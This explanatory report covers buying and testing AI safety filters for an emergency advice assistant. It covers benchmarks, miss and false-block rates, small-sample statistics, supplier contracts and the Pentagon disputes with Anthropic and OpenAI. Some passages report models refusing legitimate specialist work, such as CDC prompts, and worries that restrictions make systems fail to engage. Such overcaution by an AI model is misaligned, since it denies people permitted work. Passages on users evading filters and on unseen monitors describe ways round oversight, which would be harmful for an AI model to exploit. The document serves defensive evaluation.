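There is less independent evidence on the products that a hurried buyer is most likely to consider. Young left out commercial services because their terms of use restrict this kind of testing. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) fills part of the gap by comparing 33 systems from 17 developers, including Lakera Guard, a commercial product, and Llama Guard 4, a newer version of Meta's filter. It also covers general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that the researchers instructed to act as filters. None of the three researchers supplies filters.

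The best systems caught 93% to 96% of ordinary harmful content, with few false blocks. Specialised filters did as well as general-purpose models and were about five times faster. These results are much better than Young's on new prompts, and the test material probably explains much of the difference. The input test contained 100 clearly harmful requests in each of 11 categories and 300 clearly harmless ones, and the researchers deliberately left out borderline cases. A deployer can expect a good filter to catch 93% to 96% of harmful content when the harm is obvious and falls within the filter's categories.

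Waibl and colleagues did not check whether harmful claims were factually correct when they built their test of model replies. They think a filter should recognise harmful intent and types of content, and that checking facts is a different job. A filter could therefore get the top score on this test and still pass the generator reply from the flood agency's incident.

The best type of filter also depended on the threat. General-purpose models had a higher median detection rate than dedicated detectors on three of four jailbreak datasets and a lower median false-block rate, but they were slower, and the leading closed models cost 10 to 100 times as much. Two dedicated detectors did best at spotting planted instructions. In the paper's example of the trade-off, one filter catches 95% at a dollar a call and another catches 90% at a tenth of a cent. For the flood assistant's 10,000 replies a day,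 the first would cost $10,000 a day and the second $10.

Results like these go out of date. In an earlier edition of the same benchmark, general-purpose models outperformed commercial filters when asked directly whether a request was harmful. In the 2026 edition, specialised filters matched the general-purpose models on ordinary harmful content. The two editions used different tests, so this doesn't show how much any one product improved, but a buyer should be wary of a comparison more than a year old.

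Suppliers publish comparisons too. Guardrails AI, which sells filters, ranked 24 systems in its 2025 AI Guardrails Index. Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products lead most of the categories. The figures may be accurate, because a company may build its products for the problems it measures. But the company also chose those problems, and they may not include the one a buyer needs to solve.

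### How to read a supplier's accuracy claim

Suppose a supplier tells the flood agency that its filter is "97% accurate". The agency needs to know what the supplier measured. If it was the share of all replies classified correctly, and 10 of the assistant's 10,000 daily replies are dangerous, a filter that blocks nothing scores 99.9%. If it was the share of dangerous replies caught, a filter that blocks everything scores 100%.

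*Omni-UBench* (2026) tests filters that handle other media as well as text. One small model scored 80.3 on safety but only 34.5 on utility, the lowest of all, because it classed many harmless requests as harmful. The agency should ask for both the miss rate and the false-block rate from the same test.

A supplier that tests on its own examples has probably built its filter around similar ones. Anyone can inspect public test sets, but the filter may have been trained on them. Waibl and colleagues also warn that several well-known sets measure whether a particular model refuses, and that their prompts are often tailored to that model, which distorts a filter's score. It would be most useful for the flood agency to ask whether the test included any well-meant but dangerous advice, because if it didn't, the 97% has almost no bearing on the incident.

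In the earlier invented example, the filter caught 85% of harmful replies at one threshold and blocked only 2.5% of harmless ones at the other. A vendor could truthfully advertise both numbers, even though no buyer could get both at once. The agency should ask for both rates measured at the threshold it intends to use.

A single figure for a filter's performance often covers only English, as all of Young's figures do. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) lists multilingual content among the areas that outside filters may not fully cover. Wang and colleagues tested filters on 315 harmful requests in Bengali. At the input stage, WildGuard let through 80% and the original Llama Guard 95%. The model gave harmful answers to only about 4% of the requests, so these misses did little damage in that test. The same misses could matter a great deal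 with a model that answers Bengali questions more readily. An agency that serves Bengali speakers should ask for a separate Bengali figure.

A product name can cover several quite different filters. The three versions of Llama Guard in Young's test caught 4.5%, 21.8% and 57.6% of the same harmful prompts, and the one that caught the most also failed to clear 36% of the harmless ones. A supplier might quote results for its largest model but offer a smaller, faster one, or quote a test from before its last update. The agency should ask for the exact version, settings and test date, and for written confirmation that the same version and settings will be running on Friday. If the supplier can't provide these, the agency will learn more from testing the filter on a few dozen of its own examples than from the 97% figure.

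## Testing a filter in the days available

Staff can try a filter on a few dozen examples in an afternoon, which will usually reveal if it lacks the right category. To decide whether to switch it on, the flood agency also needs to estimate the filter's miss rate and false-block rate on the assistant's own replies. Staff can make rough estimates in three working days, from Wednesday to Friday.

| Day | Work | Result |
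|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Rebuild the incident, write variants, sample harmless replies and label everything | About 1,200 labelled replies |
| Thursday | Run the filter on some of the labelled replies and start shadow mode | A first count of misses and false blocks |
| Friday | Choose a threshold, check it on the remaining replies and list what nobody tested | A written result for the official who decides |

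The agency should write down the result it requires before anyone tests the filter. An official who sees the results first, while a minister is waiting, may be tempted to accept them whatever they are. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, starts with the same step.

### Collecting the test items

Staff start with the exact question, leaflet and reply from the incident. They run the question through the assistant about 20 times, because the wording of its answer will vary, and then change one detail at a time. They swap the generator for a petrol pump or a barbecue, swap the hallway for a garage, or ask in Bengali or as a follow-up to another question. They also need a similar but harmless reply for each dangerous one, such as advice to run the generator outdoors and well away from windows. A filter that blocks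 both is probably reacting to the word "generator".

The agency also needs dangerous replies about other hazards. A fire officer, an electrician and a poisons specialist could together list 40 hazards, such as wet sockets and mixed cleaning products, and write ten replies for each. A chatbot could write them faster, but its replies may be too easy for the filter to catch. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that a language model wrote from a general instruction with questions built from a detailed list of topics, countries and types of user. One filter let through 2% of the general questions about self-harm and 47% of the detailed ones. Some of the detailed questions took the viewpoint of researchers or health workers, so letting some of them through may have been correct.

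For the harmless items, staff take 600 replies at random from the assistant's recent logs and remove names and addresses. They then add about 200 replies to people whom the filter is especially likely to block by mistake. In a flood, these people might include a resident whose oxygen machine needs a generator, a contractor asking about fuel, and people who write in Bengali or in great distress. Staff should also test each language separately. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a test of a manufacturer's internal chatbot in which guardrails that passed in English failed in Chinese.

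Staff should keep the difficult harmless replies separate from the random ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against AI-generated impersonation, warns that a defence may pass fewer deliberately difficult harmless cases than ordinary ones. If the agency mixed the two groups, it would probably overestimate how many ordinary replies the filter blocks.

### Why people should label the items

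Two people label each reply separately as dangerous or harmless, using a written definition, and a third settles disagreements. If a dangerous reply takes two minutes to write and each label takes 30 seconds, the job takes about 33 hours, or a full day for five people. Labellers shouldn't judge replies they wrote. If the material concerns self-harm or abuse, managers should share out the work, because reading it for hours can be distressing.

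Having a second filter label the replies to save that day is unsafe, as Rashid and colleagues' results show. They put their self-harm questions to four leading models, and a language model with detailed instructions rated the answers. On the detailed questions, it rated between 9.89% and 25.49% of the answers as unsafe, depending on the model. Three filters then judged the questions and answers together, and flagged 0.56%, 1.44% and 4.21% of them. (The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.06%, but that figure doesn't appear in its table of results.) A deployer who used the third filter to grade an assistant would report more than seven times as many unsafe answers as one who used the first.

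Rashid and colleagues conclude that the filters have critical deficiencies. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the filters disagree, because the rater and the filters applied different rules. The rater could mark an answer as risky for not offering sources of help. Two of the filters used their standard policies, and the third used a short rule against content about harming oneself or others.

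The rater also made mistakes. When people checked 700 of its ratings, including some on medical questions, they found 60 errors, or 8.6%. If the self-harm ratings had the same error rate and every error was a safe answer marked as unsafe, the average rate of unsafe answers would fall from about 16% to about 8%, still nearly twice the highest figure for any filter. So the filters probably missed a lot, but the paper doesn't name them, and a buyer can't use the results to choose one.

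Using a second filter to grade the new one is most misleading when both have the same weaknesses. For example, the new filter might catch 60 of 100 dangerous replies. If the second filter recognises only 50 of the 100 as dangerous, and the new filter caught all 50, the agency would record no misses in 50 dangerous replies, although the true miss rate is 40%.

A tester who knows a weak grader's error rates can sometimes correct for them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) does this for an automated grader that caught only about a fifth of the faults in agents that handle transactions. If such a grader reports faults in 10% of cases, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, depending mainly on how often the grader raises false alarms. If it reports none, the correction doesn't work.

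Automated labelling can still save time on a larger test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI testing bodies, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. A deployer with only 1,200 items may as well have people label all of them.

### When harmful requests are rare

About one in a thousand of the flood assistant's replies is dangerous. Suppose a national service receives 200,000 requests a day, of which the same proportion, 200, are harmful, and is considering a filter that misses 15% of them. The table compares two possible false-block rates.

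| | False-block rate 9% | False-block rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 170 | 170 |
| Harmful requests let through | 30 | 30 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 17,982 | 999 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 0.9% | 14.5% |
| Staff needed to review every block, at a minute each | 38 | 2 or 3 |

Researchers call the share of blocks that are right "precision". If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

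precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show that precision falls towards zero as harmful cases become rarer, unless the false-block rate falls too. A supplier can therefore quote a precision figure that is accurate but useless to the buyer. The filter in the first column would have a precision of 90% on a test set in which half the items are harmful, but its precision is under 1% on the national service's traffic.

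A filter can have high precision and still miss most of the harm, as *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out. A filter that blocked only one request a day, correctly, would have perfect precision but miss 199 of the day's 200 harmful requests. Researchers use a separate measure, "recall", for the share of harmful requests that a filter catches, which is one minus the miss rate.

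The service won't know exactly how many requests are harmful, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends calculating precision across a plausible range. With the lower false-block rate, precision would be about 2% if 20 requests a day were harmful and 63% if 2,000 were.

That paper also suggests checking only the points where a decision matters most. Suppose the national service ran the filter only on requests about equipment, electricity or chemicals, and these made up a tenth of its traffic but included 190 of the 200 harmful requests. With the same miss rate and the lower false-block rate, the filter would block about 162 harmful requests and 99 harmless ones, for a precision of 62%. Misses would rise from 30 to about 38, because ten harmful requests would never reach the filter. The false-block rate might rise too, since a harmless question about generators is harder to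 recognize as harmless than one about opening hours.

A filter with low precision can still be useful. At a false-block rate of 0.5%, the service blocks about six harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That may be worthwhile if the harm is carbon monoxide poisoning and a blocked resident immediately gets a telephone number. At 9%, the service blocks about 106 harmless requests for each harmful one, and residents may stop using it.

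### Running in shadow mode and choosing a threshold

Shadow mode is a good way to measure false blocks. Nearly all live traffic is harmless, so most of the items the filter marks will be false blocks, and staff need to read only the marked items. If the flood assistant sends 10,000 replies a day and the false-block rate is 0.5%, the filter would mark fewer than 60 replies a day, and staff could read them all. If the agency has turned off advice since the incident, the assistant can still write answers to incoming questions without displaying them, and staff can run the filter on those answers.

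Misses are much harder to find this way. In the national example, the filter lets through 30 harmful requests among almost 199,000 harmless ones, or about one in 6,600. Someone who read 600 of the requests it lets through, chosen at random, would most likely find no harmful ones. To find misses, the agency therefore needs the dangerous replies its experts wrote.

On Thursday, staff compare thresholds using 100 of those replies, which cover ten hazards, and the shadow-mode results. Suppose the national service can spare three people to review blocks. At one minute per block, they can review 1,440 a day. If 170 of those blocks are correct, that leaves time for 1,270 false blocks, a rate of about 0.6%. Staff choose the lowest threshold that stays within this limit. If the filter still misses too much at that threshold, it fails the test and advice should stay off.

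On Friday they run the filter at the chosen threshold on the other 300 dangerous replies and the 600 random harmless ones. A threshold tends to do better on the replies used to choose it than on new ones. Keeping the other 30 hazards for Friday also shows how the filter handles hazards that didn't influence the choice.

### What small samples prove

If a filter misses none of 300 dangerous replies, the agency can say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below about 1%, because a filter with a 1% miss rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching them all. When a test finds no errors, staff can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of items tested. No false blocks in 600 harmless replies therefore puts the false-block rate below about 0.5%, again with 95% confidence. At the national service, that result would still be compatible with 999 false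 blocks a day.

Most tests find some errors. If a filter misses 15 of 100 dangerous replies in a test, its true miss rate is probably between about 9% and 23%. With 200 harmful requests a day, roughly 18 to 46 would get through.

A bad filter is easier to identify. If the false-block rate is 9%, a test on 50 harmless replies has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. A few hours of testing will therefore rule out many unsuitable filters, which is a fair argument for acting quickly. It is also fair to object that a filter with no false blocks in 50 replies could still wrongly block up to about 6% of harmless ones.

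Each group of users needs a separate figure. If 30 of the harmless replies are in Bengali and the filter blocks none of them, its false-block rate in Bengali could still be as high as 10%.

These calculations also assume the items are independent, but ten replies about the same hazard are likely to pass or fail together. In the worst case, 300 replies about 30 hazards are only as informative as 30 independent replies, and a test without misses shows only that the miss rate is below about 10%. If staff run short of time, they should cut the number of replies per hazard before the number of hazards.

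### When users or models change

These limits apply only to traffic that resembles the test items. Once the filter starts blocking, people who want to get round it will change their wording. Suppose 200 people a day make harmful requests and the filter misses 1% of them, so two succeed. One of the two posts the successful wording online, and 100 of the next day's 200 people copy it. All 100 get through, along with about one of the others, so the miss rate rises to over 50% even though the filter hasn't changed.

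People who aren't trying to evade the filter also change their behaviour. A resident whose question is blocked may try a shorter, vaguer version and get a worse answer. As the water recedes, residents ask less about pumps and more about mould and rewiring, topics that may have been rare in the logs that staff sampled.

A model update can also invalidate the test, because the new version may phrase its replies differently. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), which studies filters that read a model's internal activity, counts a filter as damaged if an update at least doubles or halves its false-block rate at the same threshold. The agency could similarly retest whenever the share of replies blocked doubles or halves. Even a sudden fall warrants a retest, because it can mean that the filter has started missing dangerous replies.

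### Published standards and pass marks

The main published standards don't set a score that an agency's filter must reach. IMDA concludes that no single baseline could suit every application, because a medical diagnosis tool needs greater accuracy than a customer enquiry service. Its voluntary guide describes how to test and lets each organisation set its own threshold.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, sets out voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated tests. NIST suggests that such tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time or expertise. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, describes a four-stage method for building a customised assessment. It was open for public comment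 until 6 October 2026. A NIST report (2025) uses "guardrail" to mean a rule about what an application may tell users, so an application can pass a guardrail test in that sense without having a filter.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't set a score that filters must reach. A more specific standard on testing may follow, since NIST has outlined a draft that could go to the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. However, NIST doesn't expect its draft to prescribe particular methods.

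MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers the AILuminate safety benchmark, which IMDA recommends for testing for content that is harmful or illegal in a Western context. The benchmark gives testers a common point of comparison, but IMDA expects each organisation to decide what score is good enough. A deployer could measure what a filter adds by running the benchmark on its assistant with and without the filter.

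Under the UK AI Security Institute's five-step principles, developers state their requirements, list their safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute sets no pass mark. The principles are for developers of the most advanced models who are worried about deliberate misuse, and so don't address innocent questions that receive dangerous answers. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

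Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that the testing company NSS Labs has published a framework for checking guardrails in operation. F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the work, so a buyer should ask who carried out any test based on it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Such data would help detect filters that have memorised public tests, but the programme is starting with models that handle images and text.

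Without a required pass mark, an organisation in a hurry can set itself a very low one. A common minimum would make that harder, but a minimum low enough for a shopping assistant would be dangerous for a system that advises on medicines. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that defence bodies should score models against the conditions of a particular mission and approve them for specific uses. The flood agency can do something similar by basing its limits on how many dangerous replies it could tolerate and how many blocks it could review. Someone who isn't responsible for Friday's deadline should approve those limits.

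### Tests before use and tests within 30 days

Tests for faults that could cause irreversible harm, such as blocking a message from someone who smells gas, should come before the filter starts blocking messages. A blocked question about sandbag deliveries is usually a nuisance that staff can correct later.

| Before the filter blocks anything | Within 30 days |
|---|---|
| The incident and its close variants | More hazards, including any that users have since reported |
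| 600 random harmless replies and a day in shadow mode | Several weeks of blocks, sorted by topic |
| Emergency messages, the main languages and vulnerable groups | Less common languages, with enough items for separate figures |
| What happens when the filter breaks, and how to switch it off | Performance at the busiest times |
| Every tool the assistant can use to take actions | Determined attempts by outside testers to get round the filter |

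The order of the tests depends on the incident. If attackers caused it, the deployer has to try to defeat the filter first, because they found one way in and are likely to look for another. If the deployer can neither stop the service nor wait three days, it can spend the first day testing the filter on the incident variants, 50 harmless replies and a set of emergency messages. It can then switch the filter on, perhaps for only part of the traffic, and finish the other tests while the filter runs.

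Deployers have little settled guidance for the later tests. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release, reviewed the research, and found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. The agency using the filter should therefore set a date for each later test, name a person responsible, and specify what result would lead it to switch the filter off or turn advice off again.

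The written result should list what nobody tested, in words that a minister can understand. For the flood agency, it might read: "We tested version 2.1 at a threshold of 0.7, in English and Bengali. We did not test Polish, photographs, conversations longer than three messages or people trying to defeat the filter." If the supplier later changes the version, readers can see that the results no longer apply.

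## Choosing a supplier and writing an emergency contract

Someone at the flood agency should read the supplier's terms on Wednesday, while colleagues are still labelling replies, because one unacceptable term can rule out a filter before anyone spends a day testing it. The agency will have test results for version 2.1 of the filter by Friday evening, but they won't show whether the supplier will replace that version, store residents' messages or withdraw the service next month.

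The agency should sign a 90-day emergency contract, because it can accept weaker terms for three months than for five years. Within those 90 days, staff should finish the later tests and compare other suppliers.

### Seven questions for the supplier

The time limits below are suggestions, and a deployer with more at stake may want stricter ones.

| Question | Acceptable for 90 days | Needed for permanent use |
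|---|---|---|
| What data does the supplier see and keep? | Text without names or addresses, deleted within 30 days and never used for training | Only what the filter needs, deleted at once or stored where the deployer controls it |
| Where does the filter run? | In a named country, with a named cloud company | In a place the deployer has approved, with notice before any move |
| Who sets the policy and threshold? | The supplier, within four hours of a request; the deployer can switch the filter off at any time | The deployer, with a record of every change |
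| How does the supplier announce updates? | It makes none, except urgent security repairs that it reports the same day | 30 days' notice, a chance to test the new version and a way back to the old one |
| What logs does the deployer get? | A daily file with every score, verdict and version number | A live copy in the deployer's own systems |
| What happens in an outage? | The deployer's software stops or passes traffic, as the deployer has chosen; the supplier answers the phone at all hours | A guaranteed level of service and a fallback that staff have tested |
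| How does the contract end? | It expires on day 90, and the supplier can't withdraw earlier | Enough notice to test a replacement, help with the move and proof of deletion |

Flood victims may tell the assistant where they live, who in the house is ill and when the house will be empty. At 10,000 replies a day, a supplier that kept everything would hold 900,000 replies by day 90. The agency could send the replies without residents' questions, but the filter might then make more mistakes, since "Yes, that's safe" can't be judged without the question. Suppliers have a fair reason to want the data, because their classifiers lack examples from real incidents. The agency could instead offer them the dangerous replies its experts wrote, which contain nobody's personal details.

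Where a filter runs affects who can read the data. The supplier may rent computers, or the filter's underlying model, from another company, which then also handles the text. Eyre, Barbee-Garrett and colleagues (2026), lawyers who reviewed US government contract terms for AI, warn contractors that they are also responsible for their subcontractors' compliance. An emergency contract can include the same rule in one sentence.

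A safeguard can also run where its supplier sees nothing. Anthropic provides a version of its model called Claude Gov to US national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. This protects secrets well, but the supplier can't tell when its monitor is failing, so the customer needs staff to read the scores.

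Default settings can obstruct specialists, so the contract should name a person who can change the policy. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the court found no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the result. The flood agency could face a similar problem if a filter blocks advice to a resident whose oxygen machine runs on a generator, and the agency can't wait several days for a response to a support ticket.

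Since some commercial terms restrict testing, the contract should also state that the agency may test the filter and share the results with its auditors.

A ban on updates lets attackers who learn to defeat version 2.1 keep doing so until the supplier changes it. The exception for urgent security repairs addresses this, provided that staff rerun their tests on the repaired version. The US defence department has a stricter routine for Claude Gov. The model can't change after installation, and the department and the cloud companies test each new model Anthropic supplies before anyone uses it operationally.

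Logs need to include the filter's score and version number as well as its verdict. Staff need the scores to work out what a different threshold would have blocked, and the version number to tell whether a sudden rise in blocks came from an update or from residents asking new questions.

The agency can compare a supplier's uptime promise with the filter's miss rate. A service with 99% uptime can be down for 21.6 hours in 90 days. If the filter fails open, about 9,000 replies pass unfiltered in that time, 9 of them dangerous. A filter with a 15% miss rate would let through about 135 dangerous replies over the same 90 days, even without an outage. The agency would therefore gain more from a lower miss rate than from a promise of 99.9% uptime, unless outages tend to come when the river is rising and many people are asking questions.

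Contracts can end abruptly for reasons unrelated to the product. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The US government's personnel office immediately blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. In TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback*, Lydia Clougherty Jones of the research firm Gartner warns that any contract can be changed or ended immediately. The agency therefore needs a fallback in addition to a contractual promise, and the simplest fallback is to turn advice off again.

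Staff can also make the filter easy to replace by having the assistant send text to a small program that the agency owns, which then calls the filter. Changing suppliers then means changing one connection. The agency should also keep its 1,200 labelled replies so it can test the next filter with them in an afternoon.

### Hosted services, filters run in-house and filters from the model developer

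| | Hosted service | Filter on the deployer's own machines | Filter from the model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of installation | Hours to days once the contract is signed | Days to weeks, unless machines and staff are ready | Minutes to hours if the deployer's contract includes it |
| Exposure of data | A new company receives the text | No outside company needs to receive it | Usually no new company, if the developer already processes the text |
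| Independence | The supplier can change or withdraw the filter | The deployer keeps the version it tested, but has to maintain it | One company controls both the model and the filter |

For the flood agency, a hosted filter that reads a written policy is probably the best choice for the first 90 days, if the supplier accepts the terms above. Staff can use that time to find out whether they can run an open-weight filter themselves. The choice may depend on cost. Suppose a hosted filter charges a tenth of a cent per reply, and renting a machine that can run a similar filter costs $2 an hour. The flood agency would pay $10 a day for the hosted service or $48 for the machine, not counting staff to maintain it. The machine becomes cheaper above 48,000 replies a day, so the national service, with 200,000 requests, has a better reason to run its own filter.

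The model developer may know its model's weaknesses better than anyone else, but if it trained the model and the filter on similar material, the filter may let through the model's bad advice about generators. A deployer that changes models may also lose the filter. Dion Hinchliffe of Futurum Research, also quoted by TechTarget, advises companies to enforce guardrails and monitoring that don't depend on the model provider, so that a political dispute involving the provider doesn't disrupt their operations. A filter hosted by another company only partly achieves this, since that company can also get into disputes.

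### What US federal contract terms cover

US agencies already have contract language for requesting information about filters. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget office memorandum M-26-04, sets out what agencies must request when they buy a large language model.

Suppose a US flood agency buys its assistant from a reseller that has added a filter to another company's model. M-26-04 requires the agency to ask for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, guidance for users and a way for users to report problems. The agency could receive all four without learning about the reseller's filter. If the agency decides it needs more information, it may also ask the reseller to disclose any controls the reseller has added that modify the model's output, including classifiers and filters.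 This request is optional and easy to miss in a hurry, but an agency should make it every time.

M-26-04 also encourages agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new components, which could reveal a filter that the reseller adds after the contract begins. However, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Even with a disclosure, the agency has to measure the filter's miss rate itself.

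The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance provides templates for choosing what to ask suppliers, writing the request for bids and drafting the contract. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about output that may break the rules.

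The rules concern truthfulness and political neutrality. Both documents carry out a 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and not to manipulate answers in favour of ideological positions. An agency might argue that the generator reply was untruthful and send a notice about it. It would struggle much more to use these terms against an assistant that leaked a resident's address or cancelled inspections without permission, since those failures have little to do with truth or neutrality.

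Fifteen business days is far too long for an incident, though it may be reasonable for a complaint about political bias, when the contractor has to collect examples and work out whether they form a pattern. If the flood agency sent a notice, the contractor could take three weeks to respond. An assistant that kept producing 10 dangerous replies a day would send 210 in that time. The deadline is only for a response, so the repair might come even later.

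Pentagon buyers can tailor the language to the risk of each purchase, so they can add a separate incident clause. That clause might require the supplier to answer a call within an hour, provide a temporary fix or switch the filter off within 24 hours, and explain the cause in writing within five working days. Both documents treat their requirements as material to the contract, so the government can terminate the contract if the contractor refuses to correct a violation. An incident clause needs the same status, or the supplier may ignore it with little consequence.

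M-26-04 doesn't apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding military forces, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. The Vanguard USA notes that press coverage doesn't make clear how the October guidance treats them. A deployer whose incident involves a classified system should therefore write its own filter terms.

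### OpenAI's control of its classifiers at the Pentagon

In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the classified networks of the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and kept control of the filters. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers. The company has "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the filters and other safeguards around the model. It won't install models on devices in the field, where they might control a weapon without its classifiers checking their output. OpenAI engineers and researchers with security clearances also support the work.

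The agreement lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions. OpenAI says the classifiers help it verify independently that nobody crosses these limits. It can terminate the contract if the government violates the terms. It argues that the limits will hold even if the law changes, because the contract refers to current laws and policies.

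This arrangement lets OpenAI respond quickly when someone finds a way round a classifier, since it can update the filter without waiting for the customer to install anything. The Pentagon has to accept that the filter's behaviour may change from one day to the next. The contract language OpenAI has published doesn't limit false blocks or promise notice before an update, though the full contract may do both.

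The published account also comes from only one side. The court order in Anthropic's case describes a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the safety layer in the OpenAI deal "safety theater". Amodei runs a rival company that had just lost its place at the Pentagon, so his opinion is weak evidence. OpenAI's confidence in its own classifiers is also weak evidence, because the company has published no miss rate for them alongside the agreement.

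The Pentagon has reportedly tried to limit refusals by contract. According to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026), OpenAI denies that the phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in the final signed version. Even if it did, a breach would be hard to prove because the phrase sets no number. A buyer with the same concern could require the filter to block no more than 3 of 600 legitimate requests agreed on in advance.

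In April, Google accepted nearly the opposite arrangement, agreeing to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The details come from the news outlet The Information, which cited an unnamed source. In The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock discusses the contract's statement that the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or certain autonomous weapons. He thinks this wording has no legal force, so ignoring it wouldn't be a breach. A deployer that wants an enforceable limit should write "the supplier must not" and state what happens if it does.

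### The dispute over Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic had less technical control over Claude Gov than OpenAI says it has over its own deployment. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the California court found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model once it was installed.

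In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which excluded its products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on them. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

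On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. The law at issue covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism of the government.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, rather than a US company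 openly building safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains, so defence contractors still have to comply with it despite the California ruling.

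The government wants control mainly because commanders have to know what a system will do when they need it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted the worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" because of Anthropic's restrictions. A filter creates the same worry even when its supplier has no political aims. If a command makes 2,000 legitimate requests during an operation and the false-block rate is 0.5%, the filter will block about 10 of them. The government also argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should make military decisions, and that a private company should have no veto.

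Developers reply that they understand how their models fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. A developer that gives up its filters on a classified network may never learn about misuse, because it can't see how its model is being used. At least 600 Google employees made a similar point when they opposed their company's deal. OpenAI adds that removing important safeguards to improve performance is the wrong way to support the military.

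Part of the disagreement is about how much testing can show. The California judge pointed out that the government hadn't explained why its own tests of each new Claude model wouldn't reveal hidden biases. This is a good objection to the claim that Anthropic could secretly change the model. It is a weaker response to concerns about rare refusals, because a test of a few hundred requests can easily miss them.

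The appeals court's reasoning could also affect companies that sell filters. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates, although the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. National Law Review warns that this reasoning would make any developer that can push software updates a potential supply chain risk. The supplier of a hosted filter can usually push updates and can also cut off the service. For a US defence buyer, a fixed version that runs on government machines therefore carries less legal risk and is easier to test.

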